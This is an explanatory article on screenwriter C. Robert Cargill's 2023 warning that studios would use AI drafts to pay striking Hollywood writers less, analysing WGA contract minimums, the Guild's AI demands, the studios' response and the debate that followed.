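# C. Robert Cargill on AI and screenwriters' pay in the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike

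## What Cargill said in May 2023

C. Robert Cargill is an American screenwriter and novelist. In May 2023, as Hollywood's writers went on strike, he argued on Twitter that the immediate danger AI posed to them was a pay cut. Generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces new text or images from a prompt) was then a new issue in contract negotiations. Cargill thought studios would use it to produce poor drafts, then pay writers less to fix those drafts than they would for writing a script from scratch. He did not think it was about to replace screenwriters. His posts survive mainly because news outlets quoted them.

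Cargill started out as an online film critic and moved into screenwriting with the horror film *Sinister* (2012), which he wrote with Scott Derrickson. The two also worked together on the scripts of Marvel's *Doctor Strange* (2016) and *The Black Phone* (2021). His novels include two about intelligent machines, *Sea of Rust* (2017) and its prequel *Day Zero* (2021), in which a robot nanny protects a boy during a robot uprising.

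### The strike

The Writers Guild of America (WGA, or the Guild) is the union that represents US film and television writers, through an East and a West branch. It negotiates with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streaming services as a group and, according to Brookings, represents more than 350 producers. Their contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), governs credits and much else, but the most relevant part here is its schedule of minimums, which sets the lowest fee a company may pay for each kind of writing. Established writers often negotiate more. Screenwriters work much like independent contractors, with gaps between jobs, so for a writer with little bargaining power the minimum works roughly like a wage scale in other trades.

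Talks on a new MBA opened in March 2023 and failed. The old contract expired just after midnight on Tuesday 2 May, and Fortune (2023) reported that the Guild had told its 11,500 writers to stop all script work immediately. It was their first strike in 15 years, after one in 2007-08 that lasted 100 days by the Los Angeles Times's count. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also went on strike on 14 July. The writers and the AMPTP reached a tentative deal on 24 September, day 146, and the Guild ended the walkout on 27 September, after 148 days by the count in the Writers Guild of America's summary of the tentative agreement. Members ratified the contract on 9 October.

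AI was a small part of the negotiations when the strike began. The Writers Guild of America's *WGA Negotiations* (2023) lists both sides' positions on 1 May, nearly all of which concern money and the length of jobs. The Guild wanted minimum pay to rise by 6% in the first year and 5% in each of the next two; the AMPTP offered 4%, 3% and 2%. The Guild also wanted larger residuals, the payments writers receive when a company reuses a film or show. For the first year of a one-hour episode on a streaming service with more than 75 million foreign subscribers, it asked for a foreign residual of $20,018, and the AMPTP offered $8,007. The studios refused to add a residual that would grow with a programme's audience.

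The main dispute in television was over the writers' room, the group that plans and writes a series together. The Guild asked for at least six writers in any room that met before a company had approved the series, and eight on an approved series of ten episodes, with guaranteed weeks of work. The AMPTP, which represents the studios, made no counter-offer. Its statement of 4 May, *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions* (2023), called the demand a "hiring quota" that would force companies to employ writers they did not need.

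Two of the Guild's demands for film writers were closer to Cargill's subject. The Guild wanted a guaranteed "second step" for anyone hired to write a screenplay for less than 250% of the minimum, meaning the studio would have to pay for a revision as well as a first draft. It also wanted studios to pay these writers half their fee at the start and the rest weekly. The AMPTP rejected both demands but responded to the first by offering meetings to educate executives about screenwriters' complaints of free work. Screenwriters therefore already had a grievance, unrelated to software, about revising scripts for too little or no pay.

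The Guild estimated that its proposals would have brought writers about $429 million a year, and the AMPTP's about $86 million. It attributed 48% of the $86 million, or roughly $41 million, to higher minimums, while the AMPTP valued the same increase at closer to $97 million. In its strike call, *Writers Guild of America Calls Strike, Effective Tuesday, May 2* (2023), the Guild also accused the companies of creating "a gig economy inside a union workforce". The AMPTP answered that the median writer on a streaming series worked for 20 to 24 weeks, and that a staff writer on minimum pay earned between $91,000 and $109,000 in that time.

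The last Guild demand in the table was for limits on AI. The AMPTP rejected it and offered annual meetings about technology instead. John August, the screenwriter of *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, said the AI proposals had at first looked like outliers in a list that was otherwise about pay. As the talks went on, he came to see them as part of the same pattern, in which studios hired writers "one draft at a time" and let them go as soon as they could. Cargill also treats AI as another way to pay writers less in his posts.

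### The posts

Cargill posted as the strike began. Vice's *GPT-4 Can’t Replace Striking TV Writers, But Studios Are Going to Try* has the fullest text, in two passages. In the first, he wrote that the "immediate fear" was not that artificially generated content would replace writers' work, but that writers would be "underpaid to rewrite that trash" when they "could have done better from the start". He added, "This is what the WGA is opposing and the studios want."

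The second passage is about copyright. Cargill wrote that the laws that stop a person from stealing a writer's work also protect writers from a machine that does the same, because AI is "just cut and paste". He addressed a "you" who might do the stealing, which suggests that he was answering another user, though Vice printed only his side. His point about pay is separate and would hold even if he were wrong about the technology or the law, because a studio could underpay a writer to fix an AI draft whether or not the software had copied anything.

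Other writers were making similar remarks that week, so it is easy to credit Cargill with more than he wrote. Just before Cargill's posts, Vice quoted a Vox interview in which August explained how the trick might work. A studio would generate ideas or drafts with AI, declare them "source material" (the contract's term for existing work, such as a novel, on which a script is based) and hire a writer to polish the result at a lower rate. August's account is more exact than Cargill's. In the passages Vice quoted, Cargill mentioned neither source material nor any particular clause of the MBA.

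A third remark is less well sourced. The Week's *Screenwriters on strike*, a digest of press comment from the week after the walkout began, ends with Cargill's warning that anyone who already found Hollywood "samey" should wait until it was "the same 100 people rewriting ChatGPT". The digest gives no source or date for the line. It comes directly after a mention of an article by Liz Wolfe in the magazine Reason, which may be where The Week found it, but the digest does not credit Reason with the quotation. The line sounds like another of Cargill's posts and fits the rest of what he wrote, so there is little reason to doubt that it is his, though it is unclear where he first published it.

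The quip also goes further than the posts in Vice, which complain about the fee for a job. The Guild had 11,500 writers on strike, so if 100 people did Hollywood's rewriting, most screenwriters would have no job at all. Cargill was plainly exaggerating, and he was criticizing the dullness of the films. Still, the quip is a little awkward to reconcile with his assurance that replacement was not the immediate fear. Both could hold if revising AI drafts would eventually need fewer people than writing scripts does, but he did not say this.

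It is hard to measure how widely Cargill's remarks spread, because neither Vice nor The Week gave a count of shares or views, and they can be traced through only a handful of outlets. Vice disclosed its own stake in the dispute, which was that the Guild also represents the staff of Motherboard, its technology section. On 4 May the site Tech Newsday ran a short item by Jim Love, *Writers Guild of America goes on strike over generative AI use* (Love, 2023), which repeated Cargill's sentences almost word for word, with "material" in place of "that trash". It credited Vice at the end but never named Cargill. Cargill, a writer on strike, had given his opinion that the studios wanted cheap rewrites, but Love reported as fact that "the studios want it".

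### The argument step by step

The posts in Vice do not explain how the underpayment would come about. A producer with an idea but no script ordinarily has to hire a writer for the first draft and pay a first-draft fee. If software has already generated a text, the producer can describe the writer's job as fixing it, even if the text is bad.

With that step added, the argument in the posts is roughly as follows. The numbering is not Cargill's, and he only partly stated premise 4.

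1. Generative AI will soon give producers draft scripts at almost no cost. (A forecast, which the posts take for granted.)
2. The draft will be bad enough that a studio needs a human writer to fix it. (Also a forecast, although "that trash" treats it as settled.)
3. A writer who revises an existing script earns less than one who writes a script from scratch. (A fact about pay, at least at the bottom of the scale: the MBA's minimums for a rewrite, or for the lighter revision called a polish, are lower than its minimum for a full screenplay.)
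4. Making a good script out of a bad AI draft takes about as much skill and labour as writing a good script in the first place. (A judgement about the craft, and the likeliest reading of his remark that writers could have done better from the start.)
5. Studios want the saving and will take it unless the contract stops them. (A claim about motive.)

Unless the contract forbids it, studios will therefore pay writers less for work that is worth just as much, and will do so before AI can write a usable script alone.

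The word "underpaid" depends on premise 4. If fixing the draft took a third as long as writing a script, a writer paid a third of the fee would be earning the usual rate for a smaller job, and the complaint would be about having less work. Cargill's argument requires the AI draft to be nearly useless to the writer but still count as a script when the studio sets the fee.

Premises 1 and 2 also limit Cargill's argument to the period when the software is good enough for a producer to use but bad enough that someone has to fix its output. Once it improves past that point, nobody has to hire the rewriter, and the fear of replacement that Cargill set aside comes back. His word "immediate" allows for this, because he was describing only the first thing that would go wrong.

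August thought the timing of the talks was lucky. He told Vice that AI-generated material was already a factor, and that it was better to negotiate in 2023 than a year later, when the systems might be entrenched. Time (2023) reported on 4 May that writers had struck in 2007 for higher residuals from streaming, when that industry was still new. Streaming services later came to dominate the business. This precedent shows that a union can be right to fight over something small, but it can't show that AI drafts would grow as streaming did.

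Cargill's claim about the studios' motive had the least evidence. In their statement of 4 May, the studios said that they valued the work of creative people and that AI needed "a lot more discussion", which neither confirms nor rules out a plan for cheap rewrites. The posts that Vice quoted cite no memo or job offer, though Cargill's phrase "the studios want" sounds like a report from inside the business. The closest public evidence for the claim was the AMPTP's refusal of the Guild's demands. Anyone could, however, check premise 3 in May 2023 against the MBA's published rates.

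## How an AI draft could have cut a writer's pay

Under the MBA, a writer's minimum fee depended partly on what the studio already had when it hired the writer. A studio with an AI-generated text could therefore try to lower the fee in two ways. It could treat the text as an existing script and pay the next writer for a rewrite, which is the job Cargill described. Or it could treat the text as source material and pay for an adaptation, as August warned. The writer would have lost much less up front on an adaptation than on a rewrite, but an adaptation also threatened later payments.

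### Literary, source and assigned material

The Writers Guild of America's *Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2020), which expired as the strike began, calls what writers produce *literary material*. The term covers stories, outlines, dialogue, screenplays and treatments (prose versions of a film that a writer can turn into a script). The definition does not mention who or what wrote the material.

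The Writers Guild of America East's *Screen Credits Manual* defines *source material* as published or produced work that a company assigns as the basis for a script, such as a novel or a play, plus any other material "written outside of the Guild's jurisdiction". A screenplay can also qualify. The Writers Guild of America's *Survival Guide* gives the example of a spec screenplay, one written without a commission.

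*Assigned material* is whatever the company gives the writer to work from. It can include research or another Guild writer's draft, neither of which is source material. Assigned material affects the fee because a writer on minimum pay gets an extra payment for a screenplay unless the company "in good faith" supplies a novel, play, treatment or story to base it on. A studio that handed over a one-line premise from ChatGPT would still have owed the extra payment, because a bare idea is not on that list, although The Week described the fear as lower pay for "adapting" an idea. To avoid the payment, the studio would have had to supply something closer to a full story.

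### The fees compared

This example assumes a writer on minimum pay and a film that costs $5 million or more, which the MBA classes as high budget. The Writers Guild of America's *Schedule of Minimums* (2021) gives the following rates for the year to 1 May 2023, the last before the strike.

| How the studio classes the job | Minimum fee | Shortfall against an original screenplay |
|---|---|---|
| Original screenplay, with treatment | $152,461 | – |
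| Adaptation, with treatment | $132,149 | $20,312 |
| Rewrite | $40,622 | $111,839 |
| Polish | $20,312 | $132,149 |

If the studio had called the AI text source material, the writer would have lost about 13% of the fee, the extra payment for working without assigned material. If the studio had called it a script, the writer would have lost 73%, or more if the studio paid only for a polish. Under the MBA, a rewrite significantly changes the plot, the story line or the relationships between characters, while a polish changes only dialogue, narration or action. A draft as bad as the one Cargill imagined would presumably need a rewrite.

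The $111,839 gap somewhat overstates the loss, because the full fee also covered a treatment, which a rewriter doesn't have to produce. The minimum for an original screenplay without a treatment was $111,694, or $71,072 more than for a rewrite. But companies also paid 23.25% on top of a writer's fee into pension, health and parental-leave funds. A drop from $152,461 to $40,622 would have cut those contributions by about $26,000.

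The MBA also had a safeguard that complicates Cargill's complaint. A company could keep a writer on minimum pay working on a job only for as many weeks as the fee would cover at the minimum weekly rate. At $6,610 a week, that was about six weeks for a rewrite and 20 for an adaptation with a treatment. If the company asked in writing for more time, it owed the weekly rate for the extra weeks. On paper, a rewrite that took as long as writing a script would have paid about the same.

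This worked only if the company put the request in writing, and screenwriters were already complaining about unpaid revisions. A writer who spent 20 weeks fixing an AI draft without a written request would have earned $40,622, about $2,000 a week.

### Credit and later payments

The company normally owns the script, but the MBA licenses some rights, which the Guild calls *separated rights*, back to the writer of an original story. According to the Writers Guild of America's member guide *Theatrical Separated Rights*, they include the right to publish the script or a book based on it, and to stage the story if the company does not. They also entitle the writer to payments for sequels and a chance to buy back an original script that the company has not produced within five years. To get these rights, the writer must also receive a "Story by", "Written by" or "Screen Story by" credit.

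A company can put these rights at risk by assigning the writer a story from outside the Guild's jurisdiction. The writer then qualifies only if they create a substantially different story or if the assigned material was never actually available. An AI-generated treatment might have put the rights at risk in this way if it counted as source material. So might an AI-generated character, because a company-supplied character can disqualify the writer if it contributes substantially to the final screenplay. For a film that led to sequels, losing separated rights could easily cost the writer more than the $20,312 difference in the initial fee.

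The effect on residuals is less clear. Vox reported that adaptations carried different terms, particularly for residuals, according to a passage a reader quoted beneath Understanding AI's *Hollywood writers strike to keep AI out of their industry*. For films, though, the Guild's schedule sets the same residual rates for original and adapted scripts. Credited writers share 1.2% of the distributor's gross receipts from television and streaming.

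The writer therefore risked losing the credit. Someone who rewrites another person's script may receive no credit, and so no residuals. But if software produced the earlier draft, a lone rewriter would have no earlier human writer to compete with and might well have kept the screenplay credit.

### Who stood to lose most

Many screenwriters earned well above the minimum. In the Writers Guild of America East's *2021 Screen Compensation Guide*, the median pay for a deal that guaranteed only a first draft was $250,000, or $293,750 at the studios, and the highest was $2 million. A writer who can get such fees can refuse to treat a bad draft as a head start and quote a price for the work it needs. Cargill, who had a Marvel film credit, could presumably do this.

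A new writer has much less power to argue. If the studio could class the job as a rewrite, the MBA guaranteed that writer only $40,622. Established writers could still suffer indirectly, since a studio that can get a script fixed for the minimum has less reason to pay them several times as much.

Billy Ray, the screenwriter of *Captain Phillips*, described a television version to Haddon in *Why AI Is the Most Important Issue in the Writers' Strike*. In his scenario, a streaming service hires Ray and two other writers for ten weeks to plan eight episodes, paying the other two the minimum. It then lets the two go and has AI generate eight "crappy" scripts, which Ray rewrites because he is desperate to protect his show. The two writers who lose their jobs suffer most of the harm. Ray is still employed, and the show gets made with fewer people paying into the health plan. This scenario is closer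 to Cargill's joke about 100 people rewriting ChatGPT than to his complaint about fees.

### Whether an AI text counted as a script

It was debatable whether a studio could have paid only a rewrite fee for work on an AI draft. The MBA defined a writer as a person and excluded any "corporate or impersonal purveyor" of literary material. The AMPTP relied on this clause in its statement of 4 May, adding that AI-generated material would not be eligible for writing credit. The Guild could have gone further and argued that if no writer has worked on a project, there is no screenplay to rewrite, so the person who fixes the AI text is the first writer and should get a first writer's fee.

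The contract's wording does not settle this. Its definition of a writer determines who can claim its pay and credits, but does not limit what a company may give them to work on. A rewrite is a set of changes to "a screenplay", and the MBA defines a screenplay by its contents: individual scenes, full dialogue and camera setups. The phrase "impersonal purveyor of literary material" also implies that literary material can come from something other than a writer, although whoever drafted it was probably thinking of companies. The Guild and the studios might have needed an arbitrator to decide.

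The same definition made it easier to call AI-generated text source material. If software cannot be a writer, its output comes from outside the Guild's jurisdiction, which is roughly how the Guild defines source material. The AMPTP's assurance about credit therefore did little to protect the human writer's fee.

The Guild still had some room to object, because a company had to supply the underlying story in good faith and a Guild committee was the first to hear any dispute about whether it had. In the Vox passage that the reader quoted under the Understanding AI article, August also argued that AI text was no more source material than a Wikipedia article.

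### The Guild's three demands

The Writers Guild of America asked for three rules on projects under the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA): AI could not write or rewrite literary material, AI output could not serve as source material, and companies could not use members' scripts to train AI. August (2023) explained in *My history with AI* that AI-generated text would count as neither literary material nor source material.

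On that reading, the rule on literary material stopped a studio from paying a writer less by calling the job a rewrite of an AI draft, and the rule on source material stopped it from doing the same by calling the job an adaptation. The Guild needed both rules, since a studio that could not use one label might have tried the other. The ban on AI rewriting covered a separate risk, that a studio would run a human writer's script through software rather than pay for another draft.

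The demand about training addressed what August called the "Nora Ephron Problem", after the writer of *When Harry Met Sally*. Someone could feed her screenplays into a system and generate a "new" one in her voice. This complaint, much like Cargill's post about copyright, is about taking writers' work without permission. A ban on such training would not by itself have protected the fee for a rewrite, because a system trained only on other people's writing could still have generated the bad draft.

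August became interested in the subject after seeing a demonstration of Sudowrite, an AI tool for fiction writers, in August 2021. His small software company later invested in it, though he said that neither he nor the company had made any money from it. In June 2022 the data scientist Stephen Follows showed him an attempt to write a screenplay with an early version of OpenAI's GPT. The scenes were bad, but Follows and his partner were working with a producer who had signed the Guild's contract. August wondered who would count as the writer of such a script and whether anyone could copyright it. He took those questions to Guild staff early that July.

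A Guild committee studied the issue and recommended the proposal. That November, the month ChatGPT came out, some members of the negotiating committee wondered whether it was too early to add the proposal to the list of demands.

Haddon credits another Guild board member, Deric Hughes, with warning the Guild about AI. Hughes tried the image generator Midjourney in August 2022, heard from concept artists that their smaller jobs were disappearing, and alerted Meredith Stiehm, the president of the Guild's West branch. She and others then formed a working group on AI. The two accounts are compatible, and the concern predates ChatGPT in both.

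By May 2023 the Guild was presenting the proposal mainly as a way to stop employers from using AI to lower writers' pay or deprive them of credit. August described it that way to a US Copyright Office session on 17 May. He called a studio that no longer needed writers "the most extreme case". Cargill had similarly put the threat to pay ahead of the threat of replacement.

### The studios' position

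Two Guild negotiators gave accounts of why the AMPTP rejected the three AI demands. August wrote that the studios called the technology new and were not inclined to limit their future use of it. Patric Verrone, a former president of the Guild's West branch, told Haddon by email that the AMPTP's president, Carol Lombardini, had said the studios would not disadvantage themselves with a technology "that they knew they intended to use". Both men negotiated against the studios, and Verrone was paraphrasing Lombardini from memory.

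The studios had a reasonable case for refusing. The MBA normally runs for three years and ChatGPT was less than six months old, so a broad ban could have blocked uses nobody had thought of, including some writers would have liked. The AMPTP pointed out that writers wanted to use AI themselves without changing how the Guild determined credits, and that this was complicated because AI material could not be copyrighted. The copyright problem also gave studios a reason to keep hiring people, since a company that filmed an unedited AI script might have struggled to stop others from copying it. If Verrone's account is right, the studios may also have worried about rivals who had not accepted limits on AI.

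These are better arguments against a ban on AI than against protecting writers' fees. A studio that needs a human author for copyright reasons has to hire a writer, but it could still try to hire them only for a rewrite.

### Whether the refusal was a warning sign

Cargill was not alone in taking the AMPTP's refusal as a sign of what the studios wanted. The Mary Sue's *Studios’ Lack of Negotiation About AI Before WGA Strike Is a Huge Red Flag* interprets it similarly. But the refusal is good evidence of a plan only if studios with such a plan were much more likely to refuse than studios without one.

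I doubt the studios' refusal on AI shows that they planned to use it to cut fees. A studio with that plan would certainly have refused, but so would one that had no plan and didn't know what AI would be useful for. The AMPTP was also turning down much of the rest of the Guild's list, so its refusal on AI was fairly ordinary, and it did at least offer annual meetings.

A narrower promise would have been a better test of whether the studios intended to cut fees. They could have kept the right to use AI while agreeing to pay each writer as if the AI text did not exist. A company that did not intend to cut fees would have given up very little by agreeing. The Guild's list combined limits on AI use with pay protection, so a studio could reject it over the limits alone. The AMPTP could have proposed the narrower promise itself in May, and its failure to do so counts somewhat against it. But later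 in the strike, the AMPTP (2023) said its AI offer guaranteed that the technology would not affect pay, credit or separated rights.

If Verrone remembered it correctly, Lombardini's reported remark is stronger evidence for Cargill's forecast than the refusal is, because it suggests that the studios expected to use AI. But it doesn't show that they expected to use it for first drafts, or to pay writers less for fixing them.

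Writers had reason to want a rule even if no studio had a plan yet. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Coyle (2023), in *ChatGPT is the ‘terrifying’ subtext of the writers’ strike that is reshaping*, that writers feared AI would be very hard to stop once its use became normal. A studio that had no plan in May 2023 could have made one a year later. The Guild would then have had to fight over the meaning of "screenplay" and "source material" under a contract that didn't mention ChatGPT or anything similar.

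## Who agreed, who disagreed and why

### Replies to Cargill himself

Cargill's posts drew few direct replies in the press. Mashable interviewed him for *Hollywood writers are fighting the studios on AI* (2023), published on 3 May, the day after he posted. He described a step his posts leave out, in which a producer has an idea on the way to work, feeds it into an AI and by lunch sends the result to writers, hoping to hire one who can make it sound human. He said writers would then do "all of the creative heavy lifting" for "bottom dollar" because streaming services like to pay the minimum.

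Cargill was more careful about the studios than he had been on Twitter. He said that no studio was pursuing the scheme to his knowledge, and that he hadn't yet come across AI in his own work. His evidence was the AMPTP's refusal, which he compared to a partner's refusal to promise not to cheat. Mashable asked the AMPTP and seven companies, including Netflix and Disney, about AI, but had received no answers when it published.

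Liz Wolfe, a writer for Reason, came closest to a critical reply. She thought the Guild was probably fighting a losing battle against AI. The Week cited her view just before Cargill's joke, but nothing suggests that she was answering him. The other people in this section were debating the same question at about the same time, but not with Cargill.

### Writers who feared for their pay

Howard Rodman, a former president of the Guild's West branch, raised the same fear before Cargill's posts, warning in January 2023 that AI would let employers "put downward pressure on fixed costs". The Daily Beast's *If AI Is the Future of Hollywood, We’re All F\*cked* repeated the remark.

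Adam Conover, the creator of *Adam Ruins Everything* and a member of the Guild's negotiating committee, came closest to Cargill's argument. He told Deadline that companies might try "some cockamamie scheme" to generate a text and hire writers to rewrite it. He expected the public to hate the results and the companies to lose money, but thought many writers could get hurt along the way. NAB Amplify, a broadcasting trade site, also quotes him as saying that studios would use "the fantasy of the technology" to pay writers less.

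Conover told Yandoli and Klee, in *Why striking Hollywood writers fear an AI future*, that AI screenwriting was a fad that would disappear in a year and a half. That forecast was wrong, but his worry about pay didn't depend on it. He had reason to worry as long as executives believed in the AI drafts or found it useful to act as if they did.

Tyler Hisel, a screenwriter then developing a film for Paramount, told Yandoli and Klee that AI was not an immediate threat but might produce a whole screenplay within a couple of years. He said a studio would then have to decide whether to hire a writer "at their quote" for a first draft or give a writer ChatGPT's version to clean up. A writer's quote is their usual fee, so Hisel was describing a threat to established writers as well as to those on minimum pay.

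L.E. Correia, a television comedy writer, expected both lower pay and fewer jobs. In *Writers to the Front, AI to the Back*, she imagined studio heads getting rid of most writers and paying the rest as little as possible to rewrite the software's output as "AI custodians". She wasn't worried about an all-AI writers' room within the next year. Her account is satire and adds no evidence about executives' plans, but it connects Cargill's complaint about fees with his joke about the 100 rewriters, because a studio could cut writers and then underpay the ones it kept.

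### People who expected AI to do most of the work

Dylan Budnick, a programmer and AI consultant, told Yandoli and Klee that OpenAI's models could easily produce most elements of a screenplay. He said a prompt asking for a detective-noir film in which Spider-Man meets Batman would yield about 50 pages, which "whoever has creative control" could then read and edit. If he was right, Cargill was worrying about the wrong thing when he worried about underpaid rewriters, because a producer who could fix the draft personally would not need to hire one.

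Budnick's evidence was thin. The Column's *As TV Writers Strike, US Media Uncritically Echoes Film Studio Execs’ Bogus* reports that its writer asked him for a 50-page AI script that could replace a writer's labour. He didn't send one, and replied that whether a script was "good enough" on the first pass was a matter of opinion.

Amy Webb, the founder of the Future Today Institute, made the narrower claim that AI might get a script for a formulaic series such as *Law & Order* 80% of the way there, and that writers willing to cross the picket line could finish it. Her scenario is the same as Cargill's, except that the AI produces a better draft.

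In a tweet that NAB Amplify quotes, the novelist Hugh Howey predicted that within a year or two people would give an AI a film script and watch the finished film the same day, and that production costs would fall to zero. He was predicting the end of cameras and sets, but the process he described still starts with a script. His prediction leaves open whether a person would write that script and what they would earn for it, so it doesn't show whether he agreed with Cargill.

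### People who thought the threat overblown

Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, argued that AI would soon write passable scripts but that studios had no use for them, because thousands of amateurs already write passable scripts and fail to sell them. Guild members make a living because their scripts are much better than average, and Lee thought software trained on old text would struggle to match their sense of what audiences currently wanted. He still thought the Guild was sensible to ask for limits on AI in 2023, since studios might ask for little in return while the limits didn't yet matter much.

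Lee was inclined to disagree about labour, though. He compared screenwriting with programming, where fixing the mistakes in AI-generated code was often quicker than writing a function from scratch. He suggested that by 2033 a writer might draft some bullet points, have a model turn them into five or ten scripts, and refine the best.

The Column rejected this in an essay arguing that rewriting a bad draft takes longer than having a competent writer start afresh. "There's another word for rewriting: it's called 'writing,'" it said. Defenders of AI had pointed to a *South Park* episode from March 2023 made with help from ChatGPT, but the essay noted that nobody had shown the software saved any work. It accused studios of hyping AI to make writers feel replaceable, and the press of helping them.

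The essay reads as an attack on the whole AI scare, but it supports Cargill on the point most important to his argument. It calls Conover's fear of a rewriting scheme "far more reasonable" than the fear of replacement. It bases its claim about labour on editors' experience, which is worth something, but offers no measurements.

### People who thought the demands were a mistake

Techdirt's *The Writers’ Strike Makes Sense; Their Demands About AI, However, Do Not*, published on 11 May 2023, backed the Guild on pay but called it "dead wrong about AI". Its author had done the preparatory work for screenplays, such as treatments and lists of plot points, and said it took two to twelve weeks of drudgery, while ChatGPT could do it in three minutes. The article argued that writers should lose their jobs if AI could do those jobs better. It compared the Guild to the British print unions that struck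 in 1986 to protect typesetting jobs that desktop computers had made obsolete.

The printers are a poor comparison for Cargill's rewriters. Newspapers no longer needed anyone to set hot metal type, whereas the studio in his scenario still needs a writer but pays that writer less. The article hardly disputed this, and conceded that the Guild "might be right" that its members would have to do more work for less money.

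The three-minute example also differs from Cargill's scenario. The article described a writer using ChatGPT before anyone had bought the story, so the writer kept the time saved and could still charge for the screenplay. In Cargill's scenario, the studio uses the software first and then uses the result to lower the writer's fee. The objection does apply to the Guild's opening demand, which on its face barred AI from writing literary material, no matter who used it. Vincent Conitzer, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon, described a similar problem to Yandoli and Klee. A writer might ask software for several versions of one scene, he said, and it was unclear where to draw the line or how anyone would enforce it. He also thought the studios' offer of annual meetings fell far short.

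Thomas (2023) objected on more commercial grounds in *Writers will lose to AI*, arguing that no sane studio could accept the demands because foreign studios would go on using AI and gain a huge advantage. Thomas also thought writers were contradicting themselves by seeking a ban on AI writing while insisting that it would never be any good.

### Does an AI draft save work?

Anonymous posters in *Writers Strike*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, argued over Thomas's puzzle more directly than most of the professionals did. One poster asked why a writer doing a rewrite shouldn't get the rewrite rate. Another answered that the AI script would be unusable, so the writer would really be producing a first draft. The first poster said the problem would then correct itself, since nobody would use a worthless script. The reply was that the studio would use the script only as a reason to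 call the job a rewrite.

That reply works if the contract bases the writer's fee on whether the job is called a screenplay or a rewrite. Even an unfilmable draft might have saved the studio $71,072, the difference between the pre-strike minimums for a screenplay without a treatment and for a rewrite. The problem corrects itself only if writers can refuse the lower fee.

Under those minimums, a rewrite paid about 36% of the $111,694 due for the screenplay, so the lower fee was fair at the writer's usual rate only if the draft removed about 64% of the work. If The Column was right that the draft saved nothing, the writer did the full job for about a third of the money. If Webb's 80% meant 80% of the labour, the remaining work would have been worth about $22,000 at the usual rate, and the rewrite fee was generous. But the 80% may well not have referred to labour, because the last fifth of a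 script can take most of the time.

The experiments on AI-assisted writing are only loosely relevant. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 professionals short writing tasks such as press releases and let half of them use ChatGPT. That half finished about 40% faster, and evaluators rated their work higher. Even if the time saving carried over to screenplays, which is doubtful, a fee reduced by the same proportion would have been about $67,000, well above the minimum for a rewrite. The professionals could also ignore ChatGPT when it didn't help, while a writer hired to fix a studio's draft has less freedom to discard it.

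All this assumes that pay should depend on how much work the writer does. A commenter beneath the Techdirt article proposed paying for output instead, so that one writer who made 50 pitches with AI would earn as much as five writers used to earn for making ten each. On that view, the writer deserves the full fee even when the AI draft really helps. Cargill's narrower argument holds as long as the draft saves less work than the studio deducts for it, which seems very likely for a 2023 draft.

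### Was it "trash", and was it "cut and paste"?

Cargill's "cut and paste" is a poor description of how ChatGPT usually works. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and, during training, adjusts billions of numbers to get better at predicting the next token. To produce a script, it calculates which tokens are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It doesn't look up old screenplays and splice them together. Models can still memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and they sometimes reproduce it. Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that one of Meta's models had memorised a few famous books almost entirely.

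Calling AI writing "trash" was fair enough in 2023. Charlie Brooker, the creator of *Black Mirror*, told Fortune (2023) that when he asked ChatGPT for an episode, it mushed together the synopses of old ones. Tachel, a writer on strike, told NPR in a report carried by LAist that she had read a ChatGPT script and found the structure sound but the writing without depth or nuance. She called the experience "terrifying", presumably because the structure was sound.

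Later evidence is less favourable to writers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon compared writers from graduate creative-writing programmes with three leading AI models. Each side wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, and 28 expert and 131 lay readers compared them in pairs without knowing which was which. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), Chakrabarty and Dhillon reported that these experts preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time when the models worked from instructions and examples alone. After the researchers gave ChatGPT further training on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passage 62% of the time. The extra training and the writing cost a median of $81 per author.

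The result weakens the assumption that an AI draft must be bad. It also gives some support to the Guild's demand about training, since the experts changed their minds only after the model had been trained on one writer's whole output. It doesn't show that AI can write a good screenplay, because a 450-word passage is only a page or two and imitating a known author is easier to specify than inventing a film.

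Screenwriters still disagree. In *Paul Schrader, the Man Who Wrote Taxi Driver, Asked AI to Write*, Singh (2026) reports that Schrader asked an AI for ten film ideas and judged three as good as his own. Aaron Sorkin still expects AI to fail at human storytelling (No Film School, *Aaron Sorkin Explains What AI Gets Wrong About Storytelling*, 2026). In *AI-AI-GO!*, Myers (2026) ridiculed a new AI screenwriting tool but thought it natural that makers of microdramas, formulaic serials with a cliffhanger every two minutes, would want one. Webb had said something similar about *Law & Order*.

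### Would films become more alike?

Cargill's joke about a "samey" Hollywood has decent experimental support. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some had no help, some could see one story idea from GPT-4, and some could see up to five. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, and the weaker writers gained most, so each writer had a reason to take the help. But those stories resembled one another more than the unaided ones did.

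Most of the participants were not professionals, and eight sentences is much shorter than a film script. A professional may also react against a bland suggestion. Brooker told Fortune that ChatGPT's imitation made him notice his own habits, and he decided to throw out his idea of what a *Black Mirror* episode was.

A commenter who appears to be the author of the Techdirt article blamed sameness on the way studios choose scripts. He said junior staff recommend safer scripts because a flop could hurt their careers, and their bosses do the same, so the least original projects reach the top. He thought AI would help because it has no career to protect. But the people choosing among its suggestions would still have careers to protect, and the AI drafts they received would already be more alike.

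### Who owns the scripts

Cargill's point about copyright runs into a problem of ownership. In *Speaking to the FTC about generative AI*, August (2023) told the Federal Trade Commission that Guild writers do not hold the copyright in the scripts they write for studios. These are works made for hire, so the law treats the employer as the author. If an AI company unlawfully copied a produced screenplay, it would normally be up to the studio to sue. If a studio trained a model on scripts it owned, the writers could not use copyright to stop it and would need a term in their contract.

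Writers own a script they write without a commission until they sell it, and novelists usually keep the copyright in their books, so Cargill probably had more protection as the author of *Sea of Rust* than as a writer of *Doctor Strange*. In the Mashable interview he said only that the laws against copying scripts "should also apply to machines", which is easier to defend than the claim in the posts that they already did.

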